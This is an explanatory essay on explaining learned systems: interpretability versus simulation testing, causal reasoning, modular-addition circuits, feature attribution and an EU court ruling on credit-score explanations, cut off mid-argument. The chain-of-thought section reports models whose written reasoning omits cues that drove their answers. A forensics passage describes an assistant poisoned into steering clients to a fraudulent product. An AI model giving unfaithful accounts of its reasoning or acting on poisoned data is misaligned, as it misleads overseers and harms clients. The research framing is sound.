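# Reconstructing how a learned system reached its output: reading the computation versus testing in simulation

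## Two ways to find out why a system produced an output

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Banks use such systems to score credit applications, car makers use them to recognise pedestrians, and software companies sell language models that write text and carry out tasks on a computer. Usually no line of code explains why one of these systems produced a particular output. Investigators can examine what the system computed when it produced the output and build a runtime explanation from that. They can also run the system in constructed situations and observe how its behaviour changes, which is called simulation-based testing. Much confusion comes from treating a test result as a description of the computation, or a description of the computation as a test result.

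### A refused loan

Suppose a bank trains a system on its past loans. Maria applies for a loan, listing an income of 31,000 euros, one year in her current job and two missed payments. The system refuses her application, and she asks why.

An investigator who tests in simulation changes the system's inputs and compares the outputs, without examining its internals. She resubmits Maria's application with one missed payment instead of two, then with none, then with the original two but three years in her job. If the system approves only the version with no missed payments, she has learned that the refusal depended on them in Maria's case. She can also run 10,000 invented applicants through the system to see whom else it refuses.

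An investigator who reads the computation starts with the intermediate values the system computed in reaching the refusal. She looks for values that track something recognisable, such as a history of unreliable payment, and traces how they affect the output. Then she changes one of them inside the system to check whether the output changes as she predicted.

### Weights and activations

Most of these systems are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum to the next layer, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. For example, a unit that receives Maria's two missed payments and her one year in the job, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5, computes 2 × 1.5 + 1 × (−0.5) = 2.5 and passes that on. For someone with no missed payments and four years in the job, the sum is −2,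 so the unit passes on 0.

After training, the weights are the same for every applicant. The numbers the units compute, such as the 2.5, are called activations, and they differ from one applicant to the next. During training, an automatic procedure repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the right answers in the data and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Nobody chose the 1.5 or labelled the unit. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) describe networks with millions or even billions of learned values and note that it often remains unknown how this structure turns inputs into outputs.

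They argue that testing cannot replace that knowledge. One of their examples is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures with the text found beside them on the internet. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error. Researchers who studied the network's internals found units that respond to both images and text, which explains the error and predicts others like it. An investigator would still need tests to measure how often the error occurs.

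A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the choice is random, the same prompt can lead to different outputs. An agent is a language model that works over many steps by calling tools, such as a web browser.

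### Four meanings of "why"

"Why did it refuse her?" can ask for at least four things:

1. What happened in this run? Which application did the system receive, which version was running, and what did it return?
2. What would have happened had something differed? Would Maria have got the loan with no missed payments?
3. How did the system compute the output? Which intermediate values led from the missed payments to the refusal?
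4. How often will this recur? What share of applicants like Maria will the system refuse next year?

A run is one occasion on which the system processes inputs and produces outputs. If someone saved a record of the run, we can use it to establish what happened. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Testing can establish that, but not how the system computed its output. As Kästner and Crook point out, a counterfactual explanation can tell an applicant which change would have brought approval without showing how the internals map inputs to outputs. Even a full account of the computation behind Maria's refusal, however, would not tell us how many other people the system will refuse. To find that out, someone has to run it on many applications.

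### The effect of a change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill to define what it means to change one thing and leave the rest. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Intervening on the flame means setting it from outside the system, for instance with kerosene and a match, regardless of the knob and igniter. The meat then cooks according to the new flame, while the gas level stays where the knob set it.

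Statisticians write do(x) for setting x in this way. The effect of a change on some action is then a difference between two rates:

P(action | do(changed)) − P(action | do(unchanged))

Suppose Maria's bank replaces its network with a language model that reads the file and writes a decision. The investigator runs the model 200 times on the unchanged file and gets 90 refusals (45%). She then deletes only the missed payments, runs it another 200 times and gets 36 refusals (18%). The deletion lowers the refusal rate by 27 percentage points, give or take about 9 points for chance. She could not have got this figure by comparing applicants with and without missed payments in the bank's archive, because those two groups probably differ in income and much else.

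### One refusal and a tendency to refuse

The 27 points describe a tendency, but Maria asked about one refusal. Dawid and Musio's *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) illustrates this difference with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, saying that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found the general claim unproven for doses of 10, 20 and 40 milligrams but open to consideration at 80. In the two individual cases selected for closer attention, it held that causation could not be established.

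Even perfect data about a tendency don't fully determine what caused a single outcome. Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, imagine a trial in which 30% of headaches clear up within half an hour with aspirin and 12% without it. Ann took aspirin and her headache cleared up, but the trial gives only a range for the probability that the aspirin was responsible. Out of 100 people like Ann, 30 would recover with aspirin and 12 would recover without it. If all 12 are among the 30, aspirin caused the other 18 recoveries, or 60% of the 30. If none of the 12 are among the 30, aspirin caused all 30 recoveries. The trial can't show how much the two groups overlap, because nobody both takes the aspirin and goes without it. In general, the lower bound is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the ratio of the two rates, here 2.5. The loan refusal rates of 45% and 18%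 have the same ratio, so the probability that the missed payments caused any one refusal is between 60% and 100%.

Unlike Ann, someone investigating software can run Maria's application both ways and see both outcomes, provided the system involves no chance. With a language model, she would also need the same random draws. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists many other things a replay may depend on, including the model version, the inference settings and the state of any tools and document stores. Replays of agents are inexact for this reason.

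An exact counterfactual can still miss the cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022), a terminally ill patient dies of a morphine overdose, but her disease would have killed her without it. Philosophers call this preemption. The loan system could have the same structure if an early stage stops any application with missed payments and a later stage stops any applicant with less than two years in the job. Removing Maria's missed payments would then not change the refusal, even though they are what stopped her application. Reading the computation would show which stage stopped it.

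The same difficulty makes reproducing a behaviour weaker evidence about its cause than it seems. A refusal in simulation shows that the system can refuse in similar circumstances, but that refusal may have come from the employment stage when Maria's came from the payment stage. Two networks can also give identical answers by different computations.

### What a clean test record shows

Often the behaviour does not reappear at all. Suppose the bank repairs its system, and the investigator runs it 25 times without seeing the fault. If the true fault rate is p, the chance of n clean independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that would have produced such a record only 5% of the time:

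(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 runs this comes to 11.3%. A system that fails one time in nine would still pass all 25 runs about once in twenty attempts. Bounding the failure rate below 10% takes 29 runs without a failure, below 1% takes 299, and below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also derives the figure of 2,995, for software that reads financial documents. Drug-safety specialists approximate the bound as 3 divided by the number of patients.

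The arithmetic assumes that the runs are independent and come from the situations that matter. Twenty-five rewordings of one application are not 25 independent runs, and 3,000 faultless runs on applications from salaried employees put no bound on the fault rate among the self-employed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, adds that an observed rate always depends on both the model and how the testers provoke the behaviour, what they count as a failure and how they sample. Testers usually can't solve these problems by testing every possible input, because there are far too many.

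Clean records still provide some evidence. Kaur calculates how much 520 clean prompts should move someone who is unsure whether a harm rate is a given figure or half of it. If the choice is between 1% and 0.5%, the clean record cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the factor is only about 1.3. A reproduced failure shows that the system is capable of the behaviour, which a clean record of any length cannot do.

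### Chain of thought

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer or act. This text, the chain of thought, is in one respect part of the computation, because the network takes its own earlier words as input and they can shape the later ones. But it is also output, generated word by word like the answer, so it may be incomplete as a runtime explanation of what drove the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two paths that information can take from the prompt to the answer, one through the reasoning and one that bypasses it.

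An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, not just a plausible cause. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires a faithful explanation to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they combine. The paper collects cases where chains of thought fall short of this standard. In one experiment, researchers reordered multiple-choice options so that the right answer was always at the same letter. Models then often picked that letter on new questions, which lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, and the reasons they gave never mentioned the pattern. In another, researchers slipped an answer into the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models from early 2025, acknowledged it only about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

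Barez and colleagues also relay a warning that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem. How much the reasoning matters seems to vary with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that chains of thought tend to be faithful when the model needs them to perform well, and that models can keep writing long after the answer is settled. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) plants errors in the reasoning, checks whether they carry through to what follows, and links the reasoning's causal role to the difficulty of the task. An investigator can reasonably treat a chain of thought as a lead, but then has to check it by editing the text and having the model continue from there, or by examining the activations.

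### What the investigator can reach

All this depends on access, which comes in roughly four levels.

| Access | What the investigator holds | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The ability to submit inputs and see the results | Tests in constructed situations |
| Records | Prompts, logs, tool calls, retrieved documents | An account of what happened, and replays of the parts within reach |
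| Weights | The trained network itself | Reading activations and changing them |
| Training data | The examples the system learned from | Tracing where a behaviour came from |

Access to a system is usually labelled black-, grey- or white-box, but definitions vary. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) counts activations as grey-box information, whereas Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for access to logs and prompts but not the model's internals. Access to the weights does not normally include the training data, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes. That paper recommends that auditors have at least output access, since repeated queries are easy and give evidence about the actual system. It also says the results are guaranteed to match behaviour in practice. That claim is too strong because, as Kaur explains, the results match only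 where the test inputs resemble those the system receives in use.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a hypothetical incident in which an AI assistant at a financial firm steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, which has the weights and training data, links the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm has its logs and can show that a suspect document in the assistant's store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator with access only to outputs can demonstrate the harmful pattern but cannot tell whether the fault is in the model or its inputs. It then learns that the provider has already updated the model.

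They also rank the evidence by how fast it disappears. Activations disappear first, since the hardware may overwrite them within a single request. The exact text the model received is usually lost unless someone logged it. Weights and training data last longest, but they normally stay with the developer. A runtime explanation therefore seldom rests on activations saved during the original run. Investigators usually have to run the recorded input through the same weights and read the new activations. Their explanation applies to the original run only to the extent that the model version, settings and text were the same.

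## Two networks that add correctly by different methods

To show that two networks can give identical answers by different computations, researchers have studied networks that do a small piece of arithmetic. They can check every input to such a network and then examine its weights. A loan system has too many possible inputs to check them all.

### Adding on a clock face

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1, because the count begins again after 12. Mathematicians call this modular addition and write 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12). In general the inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer is the remainder of a + b after division by p.

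There are only p² pairs of inputs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used p = 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which gives 12,769 pairs. They trained on 30% of these and tested on all the rest. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) used p = 59 in *The Clock and the Pizza*, which gives 3,481 pairs. A computer can run all of these pairs in moments, so there is no need to estimate a failure rate from a sample.

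Both groups trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The network first turns each number into an embedding, a list of values learned in training. An attention step combines the embeddings of a and b, a layer of units processes the result, and the network outputs a score for every possible answer. Its answer is the one with the highest score.

### The clock algorithm

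Nanda and colleagues found that training had arranged the numbers around a circle. The embedding of a contained cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa, where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. On a circle, adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrap-around. The network holds coordinates and not angles, so it relies on two identities from school trigonometry:

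cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a+b−c))

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a full turn, so c = a + b (mod p) gets the highest score. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

One circle gives the right answer only a narrow lead. With p = 113 and k = 1, the answers on either side of the right one score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues examined used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Different wrong answers sit next to the right one on each circle, so only the right answer scores high on all five, and its lead is wider when the network adds the scores.

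A sum of five such cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When the researchers deleted those five frequencies, the network performed no better than chance. Deleting all the other frequencies slightly improved its performance.

### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply a value from a by a value from b, and the attention step makes this possible. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with standard attention and another with attention fixed so that both numbers always counted equally. The fixed-attention network can only add the two embeddings before passing them on, but it still learned to answer every pair correctly.

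Adding two points on a circle and halving the result gives the point midway between them:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · cos(w(a+b)/2)

½(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2) · sin(w(a+b)/2)

The midpoint therefore lies along the angle w(a+b)/2, half the angle needed. The factor in front, cos(w(a−b)/2), sets its distance from the centre, and a negative factor puts it on the opposite side. So the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The area closest to that line forms two opposite slices, which is why the method is called Pizza.

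Doubling the angle solves both problems, since opposite directions differ by half a turn and doubling makes that a full turn. The network approximates the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Its units can produce these easily. One unit passes on x when x is positive, another passes on −x when x is negative, and together they give |x|. The final score is approximately

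|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. The answer is the same, but the confidence varies with how far apart the two inputs are on the circle.

### Working out 8 + 6

On a twelve-hour clock face, w is 30° and 8 + 6 = 2. The number 8 is at 240°, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.866), and 6 is at 180°, with coordinates (−1, 0).

The clock algorithm multiplies the cosines and sines of the two input angles to find the cosine and sine of their sum. The cosine of the sum is (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.866)(0) = 0.5, and the sine is (−0.866)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.866. That point is at 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, while 1 and 3 each score 0.87.

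The pizza algorithm averages the two points, which gives a midpoint of (−0.75, −0.433), at 210° and 0.866 from the centre. In Zhong and colleagues' simplest version, the first new coordinate is |−0.75| − |−0.433| = 0.317. The second comes from the same subtraction after a 45° rotation, (|−0.75 − 0.433| − |−0.75 + 0.433|)/√2 = 0.612. The new point is at about 63°, close to the correct 60°. The score for 2 is 0.317 × 0.5 + 0.612 × 0.866 = 0.69, compared with 0.61 for 3 and 0.58 for 1.

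Other pairs that add up to 2 show how the confidence changes:

| Pair | Clock's score for 2 | Pizza's score for 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 8 + 6 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 11 + 3 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 10 + 4 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. With p = 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The fixed-attention network adds these pairs correctly by using several circles, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are closer together on another.

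### How the researchers told the networks apart

Zhong and colleagues first took the score each network gave the correct answer for every pair, measured how much it varied among pairs with the same a − b, and divided that by its variation over all pairs. The result is 0 if a − b determines the score completely. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the standard one.

They also nudged the embeddings of a and b separately and recorded each effect on a score. The effects should match under the pizza algorithm, which adds the two embeddings before doing anything else, and generally differ under the clock algorithm, which multiplies them. The two effects were 99% similar in the fixed-attention network and 33% similar in the standard one. They then stripped the fixed-attention network down to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its scores,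 compared with 75% for the clock formula.

Knowing how a network was built is not enough to tell which algorithm it learned. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention across many training runs, they found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, but wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. One very wide network with standard attention met their definition of a pizza. Only about a third of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, and the researchers leave the rest largely unexplained.

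The two networks give the same answers for all 3,481 pairs, so someone who sees only the answers can't tell them apart. Someone who also sees the 59 scores can tell that the networks differ without examining their internals, but the scores show nothing more than that. Another computation might produce similar scores, so to say that one of the networks averages points on a circle, the researchers had to derive the formula and check it against the internals.

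Even their account of the internals rested partly on testing. *Modular addition without black-boxes*, a 2024 paper on the same networks, points out that they confirmed the angle-doubling step by running every possible input through that layer, but did not explain how the layer doubles the angle. They did trace the weights in a simpler network without attention, where the weighted outputs of the 44 units serving one circle added up to roughly the cosine of the doubled angle.

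### When the difference matters

The difference in method doesn't matter to someone who only wants sums, because both networks give the correct answer for every possible input.

The difference in method starts to matter when someone modifies the network. Zhong and colleagues cut both networks down to three circles, as an engineer might do to save memory. The standard network still answered everything correctly, while the fixed-attention one fell to 91.4% accuracy, or about 300 wrong sums. With a single circle, the fixed-attention network fell to 32.8% and failed completely at particular values of a − b. No one could have predicted from the original networks' answers which sums would fail.

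The method also matters if someone treats the scores as a measure of confidence. A rule that sent low-scoring sums to a person for checking would flag pairs that are far apart on the pizza network's circles, even though the network adds them all correctly. Two loan systems that agree on 10,000 applicants may also disagree on the next one, and knowing how each reaches its decisions helps an investigator guess which applicants they would disagree on.

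### Whether these are two algorithms at all

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the two networks use the same algorithm. They took Zhong and colleagues' released networks and studied all the units serving one circle as a group. A true clock should show a ring at this stage, because it has already added the angles. In both networks they found the filled disc that averaging produces. They then trained 703 networks of each type, found the two types nearly indistinguishable on a related measure, and concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

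But their own appendices show that the two types still differ strongly in how symmetrically they respond to a and b, and that a few units in the standard networks also respond directly to the sum, as the clock algorithm requires. Zhong and colleagues had already suggested that some networks are hybrids. The difference in the scores is real, but it may be one of degree, and the standard network probably does not use the pure clock algorithm in the equations above.

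Part of the dispute is about what counts as the same algorithm. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe clock and pizza as versions of one strategy resembling the Chinese Remainder Theorem. If a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle narrows the answer to a set of numbers, and the right answer is in all the sets. On this view, clock and pizza differ like two programs that implement the same search method with different data structures. That description explains well how such networks add in general, but an engineer can't use it to determine which sums fail after compression.

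A convincing reading of a network's internals can also be wrong. McCracken and colleagues recount that one group extended the clock algorithm to explain how networks combine permutations (reorderings of a list). Another group then examined networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues found that a single network can have thousands of explanations that all pass the usual tests. They trained very small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR has only four possible input pairs, and the networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation.

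Researchers often begin by looking for a circuit, a part of the network that still produces the behaviour without the rest, and then work out what each unit in it computes. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one XOR network that gave the right answer every time. These circuits had 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each. Researchers can also start from a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network whose values behave like its steps. That method produced 159 mappings between the algorithm and the network that fitted perfectly.

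These explanations can contradict each other. XOR can mean "at least one input is 1, but not both", or it can mean "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Only the first reading implies that something inside the network represents "both inputs are 1". Even an auditor with all the weights and activations who asked whether the network represents that condition could get either answer, backed by an explanation that had passed every test.

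The number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and a test on handwritten digits found 3,209 circuits. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a study of small networks trained on similar logical tasks, also found that wider layers lead to a larger number of equivalent circuits. Training methods that push most weights towards zero were only weakly associated with uniqueness.

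Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. A pragmatic researcher can accept any explanation that predicts what the network will do and how it will respond to interventions. That seems reasonable for controlling a system, but less so for stating what caused a particular decision. The alternative is to require more of an explanation, such as passing several different kinds of test.

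Researchers can be stricter about the translation between the network's values and the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) warns that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, a match may reveal little about the network. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) use the similarity of networks' internal representations to determine when two interpretations are equivalent. The standard approach gives only a yes or no, and they propose adding measures of distance.

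### Rival explanations in language models

Some of this multiplicity may come from the search method. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The main task was to predict D after reading A B C D and later A B C, and only the frequency of the words varied. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections and could easily have been mistaken for two mechanisms. But connections found with one kind of word also helped with the others, and a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

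Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect a real difference by training small networks to follow two rules that used different components. The method separated the two rules, but it could still have missed specialisation at a finer level, such as inside a single component. They also found that a common way of scoring circuits keeps connections the search never selected, which can inflate accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

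Other results suggest that the alternatives can be real. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*. For each question, he selected 12 units and overwrote their values with those from a simpler question. For the Scar riddle, the simpler question's answer was Simba, the film's hero. This usually made the model favour the simpler question's answer, while doing the same to 12 random units never did.

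Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no units in common could each change it alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less confident in its original answer and in 4 of the 13 where it was more confident. He chose the cutoff between these groups after seeing some of the results, so the link with confidence is tentative. Still, "these 12 units changed the answer" can be true even if a few of them would have been enough and a different few would have worked too.

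Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that units can pass a common test while carrying no relevant information. Setting 12 units to zero cut a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect, which would normally count as good evidence that the 12 units help to identify the city. But when he gave them the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, almost nothing changed. The units held nearly the same values for every question, so zeroing them had only removed a constant that the model relied on.

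*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) considers circuit explanations submitted as evidence. It draws on a proposal from statistics that researchers report results from every defensible way of analysing their data. For the XOR network, an investigator would then have to report what the 45,543 interpretations have in common and where they conflict, instead of submitting the first one that passed.

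## A refused phone contract and the explanation an EU court required

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month, based on an automated credit rating from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments. The customer, identified in the judgment only as CK, wanted to know why. On 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU decided what kind of explanation she could demand.

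The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right to access the data that organisations hold about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone who faces a fully automated decision with serious effects can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information. The company had told her only a score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it went to court arguing that trade secrecy protected the rest. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that these disclosures did not explain how the score came about. The company still disclosed nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, declined to act because it thought the company had done enough.

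CK sued again, and a court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check all this. The court had reason to want a check because the score that the company had sent CK indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

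### What the Court required

The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data went into the decision, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so the Court ruled out simply handing over a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step.

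The words "actually applied" seem to require an explanation of how the system computed its output, but the Court added that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual answer, which would tell CK to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. A company can produce that answer by resubmitting her file with changes, without examining the system's internals. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, points out that the Court interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute itself, so the judges in Vienna will choose whether to accept such an answer.

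A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the contested material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. A judge may therefore still see the formula, even though it is no use to CK as an explanation. The ruling leaves open how the judge should check that a short explanation matches what the software did. The expert wanted the list of other scores for this check.

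### Dividing a decision among its inputs

Feature attribution, a common way to produce a short explanation, divides the credit or blame for a system's output among its inputs, or features. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed a widely used version called SHAP. It is based on the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a payout among players who earned it together.

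The calculation compares the applicant with a baseline, such as a typical approved customer. It starts from the baseline's features, replaces them one at a time with the applicant's, and records how much the output changes at each step. The order of the replacements can affect these changes, so the Shapley value averages over all possible orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

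Here n is the number of features, and S stands in turn for every set of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With 20 features there are more than a million sets of features, so software normally estimates the result from a sample. It also usually averages over many baseline people instead of one.

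Lundberg and Lee showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only this formula meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the system changes so that the feature contributes more.

Suppose a phone company approves a contract only if the customer's address is stable and her income is high. A customer has neither, and the company refuses her. The baseline is an approved customer who has both. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the calculation has only two orders to consider:

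| Order of replacement | Change due to address | Change due to income |
|---|---|---|
| Address first, then income | −1 | 0 |
| Income first, then address | 0 | −1 |
| Average | −½ | −½ |

Whichever feature comes first turns the approval into a refusal, and the other then makes no difference. The shares add up to −1, the full difference between the customer and the baseline. The company would still refuse her if she had a stable address or a high income but not both, though someone who saw these figures would probably think that a more stable address would help.

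Now suppose the company approves anyone who has a stable address or a high income. The same customer has neither, so the company refuses her again. The first replacement now changes nothing and the second turns the approval into a refusal, so the average is again −½ for each feature. But either improvement alone would now get her the contract, whereas the first rule required both, so she needs different advice even though the attributions are identical.

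The figures also depend on the baseline. Under the first rule, the company also refuses someone with a stable address and a low income. If that person is the baseline, both of the customer's features get a share of zero, because both people get the same output.

SHAP belongs with simulation-based testing because it runs the system on constructed combinations of inputs and summarises the resulting outputs. It needs only those outputs, although its attributions can look like descriptions of the computation.

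### Naming a change that would alter the result

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what would have had to be different for the system to decide otherwise. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because his income was £30,000 and would have offered it if his income had been £45,000. Formally, a counterfactual explanation states the values certain variables had, other values they could have had, and the output the system would have returned with those other values and everything else unchanged.

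This form of explanation distinguishes between the phone company's two possible rules. If the company requires both conditions, the smallest change that would bring approval is gaining both a stable address and a high income. If it requires only one, gaining either is enough, and the customer can choose whichever is easier.

For systems with many inputs, Wachter and colleagues search for the altered application x′ that minimises

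λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the real application, f is the system and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises distance from the real application. The search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. For the distance, the researchers suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only a few features, which people can follow more easily.

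The result of the search depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then searched for the smallest change that would bring each prediction to the average. One black student had a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a below-average prediction. The data recorded race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the first search set it to −0.3. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the search changed the student's race to white and raised the grade average to an implausible 5.3. When they adjusted the distance for the spread of each feature, the search again changed the race to white, but gave a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

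That result is evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, since it describes only one way the output could have changed. When several counterfactuals are true, a company can pick a harmless one. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, and they think large-scale statistical analysis finds systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

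The paper argued that the GDPR contained no legally binding right to an explanation, but that companies should provide counterfactuals anyway. The Court of Justice has since found that there is such a right, and the information it suggested might satisfy CK closely resembles what the paper proposed.

A counterfactual can leave out part of what happened, as with the loan system that stops Maria's application at its first stage. If the phone company's program stops at an unstable address, it never reads this customer's income. An attribution would still give income half the blame, and a counterfactual would correctly show that she needs both a stable address and a higher income, but neither would show that the program did not use her income. This seems relevant to the Court's requirement that people can tell which of their data a company used, though the Court did not discuss such a case.

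### When attributions are no better than guessing

The failure in the phone example can also occur in systems that don't use yes-or-no rules. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a broad class of methods and systems, attributions can be no better than a coin flip at predicting what would happen if a feature changed.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the attributions add up to the system's output minus its average output over the baseline. Linearity means that if the system adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients tracks how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from the baseline to the applicant.

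The theorem also assumes that the feature varies continuously, as income does, and that the baseline includes some values outside the range of changes being considered. Finally, the system has to come from a class that includes functions made of straight segments joined at corners, which neural networks of reasonable size can represent.

An example with one feature shows why the attributions fail. Suppose two credit systems use only income, and both give a score of 0.4 to an applicant who earns 30,000 euros and 0.7 to a baseline applicant who earns 60,000. By completeness, the attribution to income is −0.3 in both systems. In one system, the score climbs steadily between those two incomes. In the other, it falls until 35,000 euros and then climbs steeply. Earning 2,000 euros more would raise the applicant's score in the first system and lower it in the second, but the attribution is the same.

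Bilodeau and colleagues showed that such pairs always exist under their assumptions. For any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, there is a system that has both, because its behaviour further away can be bent until the total comes out right. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a small raise would increase the score or lower it. Call the probability of a correct answer specificity when the raise would increase the score and sensitivity when it would lower it, taking the least favourable system in each case. Then

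specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

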